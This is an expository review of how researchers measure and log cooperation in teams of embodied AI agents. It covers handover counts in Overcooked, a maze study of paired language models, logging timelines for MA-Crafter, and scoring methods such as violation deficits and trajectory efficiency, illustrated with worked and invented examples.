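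A pair of actions that passes all three checks is a constructive interdependence. Here is an example from the kitchen where both cooks can reach everything:

| Step | Action | Needs | Makes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Cook A puts an onion on the counter | A is holding the onion | The onion is on the counter |
| 14 | Cook B picks up the onion | The onion is on the counter | B is holding the onion |
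| 17 | Cook B puts the onion in the pot | B is holding the onion | The onion is in the pot |
| 45 | Cook B serves the soup | The soup is ready and in a dish | The team has served the soup |

Cook A's action at step 10 creates a condition that Cook B's action at step 14 needs. The onion ends up in a soup that the team serves. Cook A never gets the onion back and Cook B did not have it before, so the handover counts once. The actions at steps 14 and 17 are also linked, but Cook B takes both.

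Small changes to the story give a different result. If Cook A picks the onion up again at step 14, nobody has relied on anybody else. If Cook B takes it and is still holding it when time runs out, there is an interdependence, but it isn't constructive. The same is true if Cook B puts it back on the counter and Cook A then takes it and makes the soup.

The formal definition requires every fact that the first action makes true to be among those the second action needs. Taken literally, this would exclude the onion example, because putting the onion down also frees Cook A's hands, which Cook B's action doesn't need. One matching fact is enough, and Biswas and colleagues use this looser rule in their own search-and-rescue examples. In one, a firefighter finds an injured person, and a nurse needs to know the person's location to get there. The method can therefore cover information as well as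 objects, provided the list of facts includes knowing the location.

The list of facts also affects which handovers count. Suppose a nurse passes a medical kit to a teammate to free her hands, then takes it back and treats someone with it. The kit has gone back and forth, so the third check rejects useful help. Biswas and colleagues suggest recording the kit's state as "passed temporarily" so that the exchange can count. So two researchers who describe the same world with different facts could get different totals from the same run.

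The measure does not count cooperation in which agents divide the work and never need anything from one another. For example, two agents that agree to search separate rooms could be an excellent team and still have a count of zero.

### Reward and interdependence in the two kitchens

Biswas and colleagues used this count to test four agents, COLE, MEP, HSP and FCP, which are not language models. Their developers trained them by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The agents trained with a varied set of simulated partners to prepare them to work with unfamiliar partners.

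In the kitchen with optional cooperation, each agent first worked with a scripted partner that kept putting onions on the counter. The agent only had to pick them up, cook them and serve the soup. COLE earned an average reward of 36 with 0.60 constructive interdependencies per run. Two cooks who both followed the strategy would have produced about 4.4. MEP earned 43.33 with 0.83 interdependencies, out of a possible total of about 6.6. HSP and FCP had no interdependencies and earned no reward. The agents left between 76% and 100% of the partner's offers unused.

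The researchers then paired the agents with people, 31 of them in the main study. These are the averages:

| Agent | Reward, optional | Constructive interdependencies, optional | Reward, required | Constructive interdependencies, required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.21 | 1.89 | 56.87 | 11.37 |
| MEP | 50.00 | 0.92 | 44.10 | 8.69 |
| HSP | 41.11 | 1.38 | 60.55 | 12.05 |
| FCP | 22.55 | 0.97 | 35.34 | 7.06 |

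The correlation between reward and constructive interdependence was 0.81 in the kitchen that required cooperation and 0.19 in the kitchen where it was optional. (A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together in a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.) Biswas and colleagues conclude that reward is a reliable stand-in for cooperation only in the first kitchen.

The conclusion about the second kitchen is more informative, because the first kitchen's layout almost guarantees that handovers correlate with score. Each soup requires passing three onions and a dish across the counter and earns 20 points in the standard game, or five points per handover. The averages in the table are almost exactly that for all four agents. Counting handovers in the first kitchen is therefore nearly the same as counting soups, and it can't show whether the cooks passed things smoothly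 or kept each other waiting.

In the second kitchen, COLE teams received more than three times as much reward as FCP teams but had less than one additional constructive interdependence per run. A researcher who ranked the agents by reward would learn which teams made more soup but almost nothing about which cooks relied on each other.

More interdependence is not necessarily better, however. When the agents worked with copies of themselves in the second kitchen, COLE had 10.23 constructive interdependencies and HSP had 1.82, but both earned a reward of 120, so COLE's extra handovers did not produce more soup. The count describes how a team worked, and only a comparison with the reward can show whether working that way helped.

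Biswas and colleagues also report that the agents failed to take up 70% to 98% of people's attempts to start a handover in the second kitchen. They count any action by a person that could have set up a handover as an attempt, such as putting an onion on the counter. But a person may put an onion down just to pick up a dish. In the first kitchen, where an onion on the counter is almost certainly meant for the partner, the agents still failed to take up 37% to 41% of attempts. Some of these apparent failures to cooperate must therefore have another explanation, such as the pot being full when the onion arrived.

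### Comparing a team with a single agent

Sun and colleagues object to tasks that one agent could do alone, because these hide what cooperation contributed. In *The Collaboration Gap*, a study of paired models, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) object instead to tasks that only a team can do, because a failure could come from poor skill at the task or from poor collaboration. They chose a task that agents can do either alone or together.

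Davidson and colleagues had 32 models find a route through a maze of six by six cells, working entirely in text with no body to move. They tested the models under three conditions. In the first, one agent saw the whole map. In the second, one agent saw two copies of the map, each with about half of the cells hidden, which together showed everything. In the third, two agents running on the same model received one copy each and had to agree on every move. The second condition is the important control because it splits the information in the same way as the third but involves no partner. A model that does well in the second and badly in the third therefore has trouble working with a partner, not combining maps.

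With the whole map, half of the models solved nearly every maze. About a third did significantly worse with two partial maps, and virtually all did worse when they had to work with a copy of themselves. The main score is the share of the shortest route that the agents covered. If the route is eight steps long and they stop two steps from the goal, they score 0.75. These are some of the results for pairs:

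| Model, paired with itself | Average score | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5 | 0.99 | 97% |
| grok-3-mini | 0.90 | 82% |
| o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| claude-sonnet-4 | 0.48 | 23% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.39 | 1% |

All of these are older models, and the strongest, gpt-5, did almost as well with a partner as alone, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to current models. The comparison is still worth repeating with current models, because the ability to solve the mazes alone, which both o3 and gpt-4.1-mini had, did not predict how well a model worked with a partner.

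The transcripts suggest that much of the trouble came from a lack of shared terms. In one, an agent gave positions as row then column, but its partner read them as column then row. The start and the goal each had the same coordinates in either order, so the mistake went unnoticed until the agents disagreed about a wall. In its opening message, o3 typically described its whole map and explained its coordinates, while gpt-4.1-mini tended to describe only the cells around the start.

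Davidson and colleagues tested how much the opening mattered by having o3 write the first message and then replacing it with gpt-4.1-mini for the rest of the conversation. This substantially raised the gpt-4.1-mini pair's score, even though o3 had seen only half the map. Bringing o3 in later helped less the longer the weaker agents had already been talking.

Factors other than collaboration may also contribute to the gap. A solo agent wrote out a complete route and could review it, whereas a pair committed to one move at a time and could not undo it. Some claude-sonnet-4 pairs also split up to explore the maze separately, which the rules did not clearly forbid, and the scoring software could not track them. The comparison would be fairer if the solo agent also had to commit to one move at a time.

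### One deposit in several versions

Embodied tasks that require cooperation can have a solo baseline too, if one model directs all the bodies and receives everything they see. This removes the need to communicate but keeps every constraint of the task. For the iron deposit, an experimenter could run these versions on the same map, from the same starting positions:

| Version | Agents needed at the deposit | What a worse result than in the row above points to |
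|---|---|---|
| One agent | One | (Starting point: can the model make a pickaxe and find iron?) |
| One model directing three bodies | Three | Trouble meeting the joint conditions, even with nobody to persuade or inform |
| Three agents who know the threshold | Three | Trouble sharing information and agreeing on a plan |
| Three agents who do not know the threshold | Three | Trouble discovering the requirement or telling the others |

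The time limit needs care because three bodies take time to gather, however well a model directs them. In the second version, one model also has three times as much to read, which could become a handicap in larger teams.

A further version, with three separate agents and a threshold of one, would make cooperation optional because any agent could mine the iron alone. Counting constructive interdependencies would then show whether the agents still supplied one another with wood, stone and tools.

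## Recording messages, plans and actions on one timeline

The evidence of a team's cooperation is spread across separate records of its messages, plans and actions. Messages and plans appear whenever a language model finishes writing them, which may take a second or a minute, while the world changes only at each time step. A researcher needs the messages and actions on the same timeline to tell, for example, whether an agent received a message before or after setting off to get iron.

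High-level actions complicate this because the number of primitive actions each one will take isn't known when an agent commits to it. For example, a cow may block the path of an agent navigating to the iron. In MA-Crafter, navigation ends when the agent arrives or runs out of time. The default time limit is also unclear, since Yang and colleagues give it as 64 steps in their table of actions and 30 in their code. A log therefore has to contain the primitive actions and the settings used in that run.

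### Two clocks

Yang and colleagues work with two clocks. The environment clock counts steps. The cognitive clock runs in ordinary time, and the agents reason, write and read by it. To convert from the second clock to the first, they give each event the number of the last step the world had completed when the event happened. For an event at time τ, this is

κ(τ) = the largest *t* such that the world has completed step *t* by time τ.

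If an agent sends a message after the world completes step 71 but before it completes step 72, the message belongs to step 71. The first primitive actions the message can affect are those that take the world from step 71 to step 72.

Many events can share a step number, so the number alone does not show their order. Suppose Agent 0 proposes a meeting and Agent 1 commits to a plan, both between steps 71 and 72. The researcher needs the clock time of each event to see whether Agent 1 could have read the proposal before committing.

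The log also has to link each high-level action to the primitive actions that carried it out. Yang and colleagues write this link as a function, Γ, that maps a high-level action and the current state of the world to a sequence of primitive actions from step *t* to a later step *t*′. Since *t*′ depends on what happens along the way, the software can record it only afterwards. CUBE keeps a convenient record of this link, listing the primitive actions that belong to each high-level action and marking at every step whether the high-level action is starting, in progress or ending.

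### The four stages of an agent

At any moment, each agent is in one of four stages:

| Stage | What the agent is doing | Can it send messages? | What ends the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Making a plan | Yes | It commits to a plan |
| Waiting | Holding a plan while another agent has none | No | Every agent has a plan, or a message arrives |
| Executing | Carrying out its plan | No | The plan ends, another agent needs time to plan, or a message arrives |
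| Interrupted | Reading a message and deciding how to respond | Yes | It resumes its plan or commits to a new one |

An agent can receive messages in any stage. They go into a buffer, which keeps track of whether the agent has read them.

The waiting stage is easy to confuse with the action of doing nothing. No environment steps pass while an agent is in the waiting stage. Doing nothing uses a step, during which the other agents can walk or collect. Agents need this action to strike the iron together. The rules in EmCoop's prompt allow an agent to do nothing for several steps at once, but the published reply format has no field for the number of steps. Researchers should therefore save the model's raw reply as well as the plan the software extracted from it, in case the two differ.

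An agent follows its plan until the plan succeeds or fails, then returns to reasoning. If it is interrupted, it decides whether to resume the plan or make a new one and gives a brief reason. The log should record decisions to resume as carefully as new plans, because otherwise an agent that read a message and carried on would look the same as one that never received it.

### What each entry contains

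EmCoop's log has one entry per step. The entry for step *t* contains

- the stages and plans of all the agents between steps *t* and *t* + 1,
- the messages they exchanged in that interval,
- the state of the world at step *t*,
- the primitive action that each agent then performed,
- the state of the world at step *t* + 1, and
- the constraints that each active task met and failed to meet at step *t* + 1.

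The software also logs the feedback it gives each agent about its plan and action. The feedback includes an error message, a category (such as a coordination error or a misunderstanding of the world) and the stage at which the problem arose (a check before the action, a check of the plan or execution).

Reference numbers would make these entries more useful. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of logging methods, describes systems that record the sender, receiver and lineage (origin) of an exchange. For an embodied team, each plan could include the number of the message the agent had just read, and each primitive action could include the number of its plan. A researcher could then trace a failed collection back to the plan and message that preceded it.

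The second is when an agent read each message, as well as when its partner sent it. In EmCoop's decentralised structure, where any agent may message any other, each member of a team of three can send up to three messages per step and receive up to three. Two agents could therefore send six messages to the third, which would receive only three before the environment advanced to the next step.

The third is a complete history of the world's states. In *Parallelized Planning-Acting for Efficient LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems in Minecraft* (2025), the software updates each agent's health, position and belongings every second, overwriting the old values. The latest values are enough for an agent to decide what to do next, but a researcher also needs the earlier ones to find out where the agent was standing when it received a message.

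### A second attempt at the iron

The following log is invented, but it follows the rules of MA-Crafter. Three agents with stone pickaxes try again to mine iron that needs all three of them, and any agent may message any other. At step 71, Agent 0 has just finished its plan, which was only to walk to deposit 7. Agent 1 is three moves away and plans to navigate to the deposit and collect. Agent 2 is two moves from the iron, on its way to some coal.

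The world now stands still for 19 seconds:

| Seconds since step 71 | Event | Agent 0 | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Agent 0 starts to make a new plan | Reasoning | Waiting | Waiting |
| 6 | Agent 0 tells the others, "I am at iron 7. Let's all collect at step 74" | Reasoning | Interrupted | Interrupted |
| 9 | Agent 0 plans to do nothing for three steps, then collect | Waiting | Interrupted | Interrupted |
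| 11 | Agent 1 resumes its plan | Waiting | Waiting | Interrupted |
| 19 | Agent 2 drops the coal and makes a plan for the iron | Executing | Executing | Executing |

Agent 1 doesn't need a new plan because its three remaining moves will bring it to the deposit just in time. Agent 2 expects to walk for two steps, so it plans to navigate to the iron, do nothing for one step and then collect.

Here is the log for steps 70 to 75, shortened to the talk and plans in each entry, the primitive actions that followed and the result:

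| Step | Messages and changes of plan | Agent 0 | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | None | Moves and reaches the iron | Moves | Moves towards the coal | |
| 71 | Agent 0 proposes step 74; Agent 1 resumes; Agent 2 replans | Does nothing | Moves | Moves towards the iron | |
| 72 | None | Does nothing | Moves | Tries to move, but a cow is in the way | |
| 73 | None | Does nothing | Moves and reaches the iron | Moves and reaches the iron | |
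| 74 | None | Collects | Collects | Does nothing | No iron, with two agents collecting |
| 75 | The plans of Agents 0 and 1 fail, and both make plans for coal | Moves away | Moves away | Collects | No iron, with one agent collecting |

Agent 0 sent the only chat message in this attempt, and the log records that both other agents read it before the environment advanced. Agent 1 carried on because its plan already fitted the proposal, and Agent 2 gave up its coal to come. The chat transcript alone, which contains no replies, could make it look as if they had ignored Agent 0.

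A log of positions alone would show three agents gather at the deposit, stand there together and then begin to leave. The agents might have had the wrong tools, or they might never have tried to collect. Adding the primitive actions would trace the failure to Agent 2, which stood idle in the step that mattered, but Agent 2 would seem to have forgotten the agreement or miscounted.

The plan shows that Agent 2 had in fact counted correctly and carried out every action on its list in order. Because of the cow, the agent's walk took three steps instead of two, so every later action happened one step late. The plan used a fixed wait to meet an appointment at a set time, and it made no allowance for delay.

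Agent 2 couldn't warn the others at step 72 because agents can't send messages while executing a plan or waiting for others. It was executing its plan from then until it tried to collect, except when it waited for the others to make new plans at step 75. It could have explained the delay only if someone had messaged it first. Prompting agents to communicate more would not have solved this, but a rule that returned an agent to reasoning when its walk took longer than expected might have. Only the stage labels in the log show whether an agent chose not to speak or was unable to.

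### When the world does not wait

All of this depends on the world not changing until every agent has a plan. In Yang and colleagues' software, each agent runs in its own thread, a part of the program that runs alongside the others. A loop checks for changes at least every twentieth of a second and advances the world by one step once all the agents are ready. This keeps the log tidy, because nothing in the world changes while the agents are talking, but it also means thinking and talking take no time in the world. If the world had advanced one step per second during the 19-second pause, step 74 would have happened at least three seconds before Agent 0 sent the message proposing it.

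In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three games without pausing them while the agent decided what to do: crossing a busy road, guiding a growing snake to food, and cooking in Overcooked with a scripted partner. The games advance at a fixed rate, and an agent that hasn't decided in time performs a default action. They measure time by the number of tokens the agent generates, so that results don't depend on the speed of the computer. At 8,000 tokens per step, an agent that generates 20,000 tokens before answering misses two steps.

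They then shortened the time per step from 32,000 tokens to 4,000. The average score of agents that plan at length before acting fell from 0.92 to 0.05, where 1 is the best possible score. These agents often carried out plans that were out of date because the world had changed. A design called AgileThinker, which runs a slow planner and a fast decision-maker side by side, fell only from 0.90 to 0.58. The main experiments used DeepSeek V3 and R1, which are older models, and only one of the three games involves a partner, so we can't use these numbers to estimate how much a current team would lose. They do show that results from a world that pauses while agents think may not hold in one that keeps changing.

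For each plan, a log of such a world should also record the step at which the agent last looked at the world, because the plan may be out of date when the agent begins to carry it out. The log should mark default actions too. In Wen and colleagues' version of Overcooked, the default is to stay idle, so a cook that chooses to wait for its partner and a cook that is still thinking perform the same primitive action. The four stages also need adjusting, because agents in AgileThinker and the Minecraft system plan and act in parallel. One agent can be reasoning and executing at once, so it needs a separate label for each.

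Physical robots don't even have a shared time step. *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (Dwedar, Hafez and colleagues, 2026) used a four-legged robot with a camera and a small robot car without one. The robots sent their positions and other readings to a server at different rates. On the server, one model interpreted the camera images and another proposed what the robots should do next, such as proceed, replan or stop. Separate software then checked each robot's movement for possible collisions before sending a command.

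Before combining readings, the server compares their timestamps. If any two differ by more than a set tolerance, it discards the whole set and tells the robots to hold or stop. Dwedar and colleagues do this for safety, because combining an old image with a current position puts obstacles in the wrong place. Mismatched times can also distort a record of cooperation. If a researcher combines one robot's current position with its partner's position from two seconds ago, the log may show them meeting at a spot they passed through separately. The check relies on the machines' clocks agreeing, so a researcher should synchronise them before each run.

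Each command carries the time the server computed it and how long it remains valid, and a robot discards any command that arrives too late. The log for a physical team therefore has to record both which commands the server sent and which ones the robots carried out.

Dwedar and colleagues saved enough data to reconstruct each decision, including image numbers, timestamps, the robots' states, the output of both models, the safety decisions, the commands and the delay at each stage. But in their published procedure, when a cycle fails an early check, such as the comparison of timestamps, the software logs the type of failure and starts the next cycle without saving the other data. A researcher studying coordination would most want the full data for those failed cycles.

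The robots in this system don't exchange messages, because the server makes proposals for both. The study is a good example of how to align readings and commands, but a team of robots that negotiate would also need to log when each robot sent and read messages.

### Stated plans and the reasons for them

The log contains what agents write about their plans, which may differ from the reasoning that produced their actions. The list of actions in a plan accurately records what the agent was going to attempt, because EmCoop's software carries out that list. The task named at the top of the plan may not match the actions, since an agent could name the iron and then list actions that take it to the coal. A researcher can catch this by checking whether the target of each action matches the task.

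The stated reason is weaker evidence. EmCoop's plan format puts the task first, then the actions and then the reason. If the model fills in the fields in that order, it writes the reason after choosing the actions. The reason may accurately describe some earlier reasoning, or the model may have composed it to fit the actions. Putting the reason first would let it influence the choice of actions, but wouldn't prove that it did.

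Even a plan that matches the agent's reasoning may rest on false beliefs about the world. Embodied language-model agents often act in ways that don't fit their partners or surroundings, a finding that motivated *LLawCo*, a method in which agents derive rules of behaviour from their past failures. Yang and colleagues report that many navigation failures in MA-Crafter came from agents giving the wrong identity number for an object. A plan with the wrong number can seem sound even though it can't work, so the log needs the object's true number and position next to the plan.

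### Order and cause

Each entry pairs the messages in one interval with the actions that immediately follow. This shows the order of events, but the messages may not have caused the actions. For example, Agent 2 gave up on the coal after reading Agent 0's message. The message may well have persuaded it, but it might have been about to change its plan anyway, perhaps because it had noticed that the coal was on the far side of a lake. Finding out would take an experiment, such as rerunning the same moment without the message.

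The pairing can also miss messages that take effect later. Agent 2's failed collection at step 74 followed from a message sent three steps earlier. The entry for step 74 contains no messages, so an analyst who looked only at the talk just before each failure would conclude that communication played no part. Reference numbers solve this by linking Agent 2's late attempt to its plan, and the plan to the message.

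The log can hide a message's influence when an agent remembers the message and acts on it later. Suppose Agent 1 mentions at step 20 that there are diamonds north of the lake. Agent 0 reads this, resumes what it was doing, and heads north at step 300, once it has an iron pickaxe. In the log, the message appears to have had no effect, and Agent 0's later plan appears unprompted.

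## Scoring constraint satisfaction and task progress

Reading a full log for every run takes too long, so researchers reduce logs to scores. COOP² scores each attempt at a joint task by how far the agents fell short of the task's constraints. Collab-Overcooked, the benchmark with two separate kitchens, compares each agent's actions with a list of actions that would complete the order. The same team can score well under one method and poorly under the other.

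### The violation deficit

Yang and colleagues give each constraint a violation deficit, which is the average shortfall in meeting it over the attempts made at a task. An attempt happens whenever at least one agent performs the task's action, such as collecting. For constraint *c* on a single attempt, the deficit is

*v*(*c*) = 1 − min(*s*(*c*), 1),

where *s*(*c*) is how fully the agents met the constraint. A deficit of 0 means that they met it completely, and a deficit of 1 means that they did not meet it at all.

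Suppose three agents strike the iron deposit in the same step, and mining it takes all three. Agent 1 has only a wooden pickaxe. Agent 2 stands diagonally next to the deposit, which puts it two cells away.

| Agent | Collecting | Within one cell | Has a stone pickaxe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | yes | no | yes |
| Agents who comply | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
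| Violation deficit | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The team gets no iron. The deficits rule out timing as the cause and point to position and tools.

These fractions assume that *s*(*c*) is *N*/*p*, where *N* is the number of agents who meet a constraint and *p* is the participation threshold. COOP² never gives a formula for *s*(*c*), but it refers to the passage that defines *N* and *p*, so this is the natural reading. The cap at 1 also supports it, because *N*/*p* exceeds 1 whenever more agents comply than the task needs. If *s*(*c*) were instead the share of participating agents who comply, it could never exceed 1 and would need no cap.

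The choice affects results in larger groups. If four agents strike iron that needs three, and three of them are close enough, the position deficit is 0 under the first reading and 1/4 under the second. Anyone who reuses the measure should state which formula they used.

Dividing by the threshold works for conditions measured by the number of agents. A dependency such as "the team has built a table" either holds or doesn't, so its deficit on one attempt would be 0 or 1.

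### Deficits for the two failed meetings

Here are the deficits for the failed attempts at the iron described in earlier sections:

| Attempt | Position | Tools | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First meeting, step 40 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| First meeting, step 42 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| First meeting, step 43 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Second meeting, step 74 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

The deficits show that the second meeting came much closer to success, although neither produced any iron.

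They miss the moment when the first meeting went wrong, because nobody was collecting at step 41 and so the step does not count as an attempt.

The average also depends on what agents do while they wait. Suppose an agent reaches the iron nine steps before its two partners. It strikes on every step until they arrive, and then all three strike together and succeed. If each strike counts as an attempt, the team has nine attempts with a timing deficit of 2/3 and one with a deficit of 0, for an average of 0.6. If the agent had stood still while waiting, the team would have had one attempt and an average of 0. The team gets the iron at the same step in both cases. Treating consecutive strikes at one deposit as a single attempt would remove most of this difference.

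Even so, the deficit is more useful than the "improvement ratio" that Yang and colleagues reported for each type of constraint in EmCoop. In CUBE, all four ratios are 0.50 for all 32 combinations of model, difficulty, team size and communication structure, so they cannot distinguish between teams. In MA-Crafter the ratios vary, but the spatial ratio equals the participation ratio in all 32 rows.

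### Teams that avoid the hard tasks

Because the deficit is an average over attempts, a team can improve its score by attempting only easy tasks. In this invented example, three teams each make 40 attempts. One agent can collect wood, but collecting iron takes three agents.

| Team | Attempts at wood | Timing deficit for wood | Attempts at iron | Timing deficit for iron | Average over all attempts |
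|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| B | 30 | 0 | 10 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 30 | 0.4 | 0.30 |

Team A has a perfect average even though it has never cooperated on anything. Team C is better than Team B at iron and just as good at wood, but its average is twice as bad because more of its attempts were at the harder task.

In COOP², one six-agent team had a dependency deficit of 0.00 and a score of 34.6, while another had a deficit of 0.17 and a score of 691.4. The first team may have had no deficit because it attempted little.

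One remedy, giving a deficit of 1 to every joint task a team leaves untried, would penalize sensible choices, such as ignoring a second iron deposit when the team already has enough iron. Using a separate deficit for each threshold instead would leave Team A with no value at the iron threshold.

### Conditions met by different agents

The second weakness is the separate count for each constraint, which gave the wrong answer for four agents in the section on definitions. In a team of six, the published condition can hold even when no agent meets every requirement:

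| Agent | Within one cell | Has a stone pickaxe | Collecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | yes | no |
| 1 | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | no |
| 3 | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | no | yes | no |
| 5 | no | no | yes |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Agents 3 and 5 might be striking a different iron deposit on the far side of the map. EmCoop's formula counts agents across the whole team, so these two still add to the total for collecting. With a threshold of three, all three deficits are 0 and the team appears to have done everything right. The formula contradicts the text of COOP², which says that a valid participant must meet all the constraints.

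The rule in the prose gives a joint deficit of 1 − min(*q*/*p*, 1), where *q* is the number of agents who meet every condition. For the six agents above, *q* is 0, so the joint deficit is 1.

Even in a small team, the joint deficit is useful because it shows how many agents need help, while the separate deficits show only what kind of help the team needs. In the three-agent attempt at the start of this section, only Agent 0 met every condition. Agents 1 and 2 had one problem each, so the joint deficit is 2/3. If Agent 2 had held the wooden pickaxe instead of Agent 1, Agent 2 would have had both problems. The separate deficits would have been the same, but the joint deficit would have been 1/3.

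Neither version penalises a team for sending too many agents. If all six gather at a deposit that needs three, every deficit is 0, even though the other three could have been mining elsewhere. A study of how well teams divide their work would need to count surplus agents as well as the deficits.

### Comparing actions with a reference

A team can meet every constraint on one task, such as collecting iron, and still be far from completing a longer job, such as obtaining a diamond. Sun and colleagues measure progress through the whole job by comparing each agent's actions with a reference trajectory, a list of the actions the agent would take in an ideal run.

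For baked pumpkin soup, Alice's reference has seven actions:

1. Pick up a pumpkin.
2. Put it on the chopping board.
3. Cut it.
4. Pick up the slices.
5. Put them on the counter.
6. Pick up a dish.
7. Put it on the counter.

Bob's reference has nine actions, from picking up the slices to delivering the soup.

The trajectory efficiency score for one agent is

(1 + β²) × *D* / (*m* + β² × *n*),

where *m* is the number of actions in the reference, *n* is the number the agent has taken, and *D* is the number that match. The setting β controls the penalty for extra actions. At β = 0 there is no penalty, and the score is the share of the reference that the agent has completed. Sun and colleagues use 0.95, which gives almost the same results as 1. With β = 1 the formula becomes 2*D*/(*m* + *n*), and the examples below use this simpler form.

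Suppose the reference has four actions, and an agent has taken four, three of which match. Its score is 6/8, or 0.75. If its fifth action is the missing one, the score rises to 8/9, or 0.89. If the fifth action is useless, the score falls to 6/9, or 0.67.

Matching has to start at the beginning of the reference and proceed in order. In an example from the paper, an agent should pick up tofu, put it on the board, cut it, pick up the pieces and put them on the counter. It does the first three correctly, then picks up an egg and puts that on the counter. ROUGE-L, a standard measure of overlap between texts, is 0.8 here because "put it on the counter" appears in both lists. The trajectory efficiency score is 0.6 because the final action counts only if the agent has already picked up the cut pieces.

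Progress completeness is the average of the agents' trajectory efficiency scores at the end of the run. If Alice completes her seven actions without waste, she scores 1. If Bob takes the slices, puts them in the oven, bakes them and then stops, he has completed three of nine actions and scores 6/12, or 0.5. The team's progress completeness is 0.75, even though the soup is never served.

Agents that behave very differently can get the same progress score. An agent would score about 0.22 if it completed an eighth of its reference without wasting an action, or if it completed half of the reference but took three and a half times as many actions as the reference contains. The first agent might need help to avoid stalling, while the second might need help to avoid unnecessary actions. Publishing *D*/*m* and *D*/*n* separately would distinguish the two cases.

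### Scoring requests and responses

The incremental score is the change in an agent's trajectory efficiency after one or more new actions. In the four-action example, the useful fifth action has an incremental score of +0.14 and the useless one −0.08. Sun and colleagues use the sign of this score to judge each exchange between the cooks.

Initiating capability is the share of required collaborations in which one agent asks for something that would move its partner's work forward. To calculate it, the software adds the requested actions to the partner's history and checks whether the score would rise. Responding capability is the share in which the partner's response raises the score.

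Three cases from runs with DeepSeek-V3, a model from 2024, show how this works:

- Bob asks Alice to cut a pumpkin but forgets to ask her to put it on the chopping board. Alice notices and adds the missing action. Bob's request fails and Alice's response succeeds.
- Bob correctly asks for some cauliflower, but Alice names its source as "dispenser" instead of "ingredient_dispenser". The request succeeds and the response fails.
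- Bob asks Alice, who is holding an eggplant, to cut it, and again forgets the chopping board. Alice copies the faulty instructions, so both fail.

In the second case, Alice had understood the request and was willing to help, but she got a name wrong. Responding capability is limited as a measure because it combines mistakes of this kind with ignoring a partner entirely.

Because any increase in the score counts as success, the published formula is also much more lenient at the start of an order than near the end. With a reference of seven actions and nothing done yet, a request for the correct first action followed by ten useless ones would raise the score from 0 to 0.11 and count as correct. Once the partner has completed the first five actions with no extra ones, a request for the correct sixth action and two useless ones would lower the score from 0.83 to 0.80 and count as wrong. Scoring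 each requested action separately would avoid this inconsistency.

### Results from 2025

Sun and colleagues ran each of their 30 tasks ten times per model, which gives 50 runs at each level of difficulty. These are the success rates and progress scores, both out of 100, for three of the 11 models in the May 2025 version of the paper:

| Level | GPT-4o, success | GPT-4o, progress | DeepSeek-V3, success | DeepSeek-V3, progress | DeepSeek-R1, success | DeepSeek-R1, progress |
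|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94 | 86 | 88 | 78 | 100 | 97 |
| 2 | 86 | 85 | 76 | 72 | 100 | 94 |
| 3 | 68 | 77 | 56 | 67 | 98 | 91 |
| 4 | 34 | 44 | 22 | 50 | 82 | 83 |
| 5 | 2 | 29 | 4 | 30 | 44 | 50 |
| 6 | 4 | 22 | 6 | 33 | 30 | 48 |

These models are all old now, so their scores are useful mainly for showing how the measures behave. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 94% to 4% between the easiest and hardest levels, while its progress score fell from 86 to 22. The apparent recovery in success from level 5 to level 6 reflects an increase from one successful run to two.

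At level 4, GPT-4o completed more orders than DeepSeek-V3 but had a lower progress score. A team that finishes some orders and makes no progress on the rest can have a higher success rate but a lower progress score than a team that gets halfway through most of them. Progress completeness is most informative when nearly every team fails. At level 6, eight of the 11 models completed no orders, but their progress scores ranged from about 5 to 19.

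Success rates also depend on the time limit, which Sun and colleagues set at one and a half times the shortest possible time. When they allowed only the shortest time, GPT-4o failed most of the tasks. Any comparison with later results has to use the same limit.

Most models with at least 14 billion parameters were better at responding than at initiating, and Sun and colleagues conclude that initiating is the main bottleneck. But Alice's score for responding depends on the requests she receives, because she doesn't have the recipe and can do little with a bad request. To compare the two skills fairly, an experimenter would need to give Alice only correct requests and measure how she responds.

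The researchers also placed models at five different points in a level 3 recipe and classified each wrong request as premature, a repeat of something already done, or unrelated to the task. Premature and repeated requests became more common later in the recipe, particularly with Llama 3.1-70B, the smaller of the two models for which they report this breakdown. This fits the earlier finding that models had trouble keeping track of their progress.

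In the final version, published in November 2025, Sun and colleagues tested 13 models and reached the same main conclusion. The models understood the goal well but were weak at starting collaboration and at adapting as a task went on.

*Beyond Task Success* (2026) tested three families of language models in Collab-Overcooked and found that teams with high success rates often coordinated poorly. They repeated actions, left requests unanswered or answered them late, and needed corrections from the software that checks their actions. Results also depended strongly on which model played which role. Prompting agents to reason about their partners' beliefs and intentions improved some measures but did not reliably solve these problems.

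A weakness of the 2025 measures is that a response raises the trajectory score by the same amount whether it comes immediately or ten steps later. *Beyond Task Success* instead uses the record of each run to judge whether a partner responded in time. It also adds kitchens where either cook could complete the order alone, so researchers can check whether working together saved any effort.

### Correct sequences missing from the list

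The accuracy of a trajectory score depends on how complete its list of references is. If an agent finds a correct method that isn't on the list, the score counts its good actions as waste. Sun and colleagues wrote the references for all 30 tasks by hand and think it is possible to list every correct sequence for tasks of this kind. They acknowledge that this would not work in more complex worlds, where a partial list would bias the results.

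Even in a simple recipe like pumpkin soup, valid actions can score too low. Sun and colleagues give the recipe a single reference, in which Alice fetches the dish last. But her hands are also empty before she picks up the pumpkin, after she puts it on the board, and after she cuts it. She could fetch the dish at any of these three points and Bob could still make the soup. She would then match only the five pumpkin actions and score 10/14, or 0.71, even though all seven of her actions are usable.

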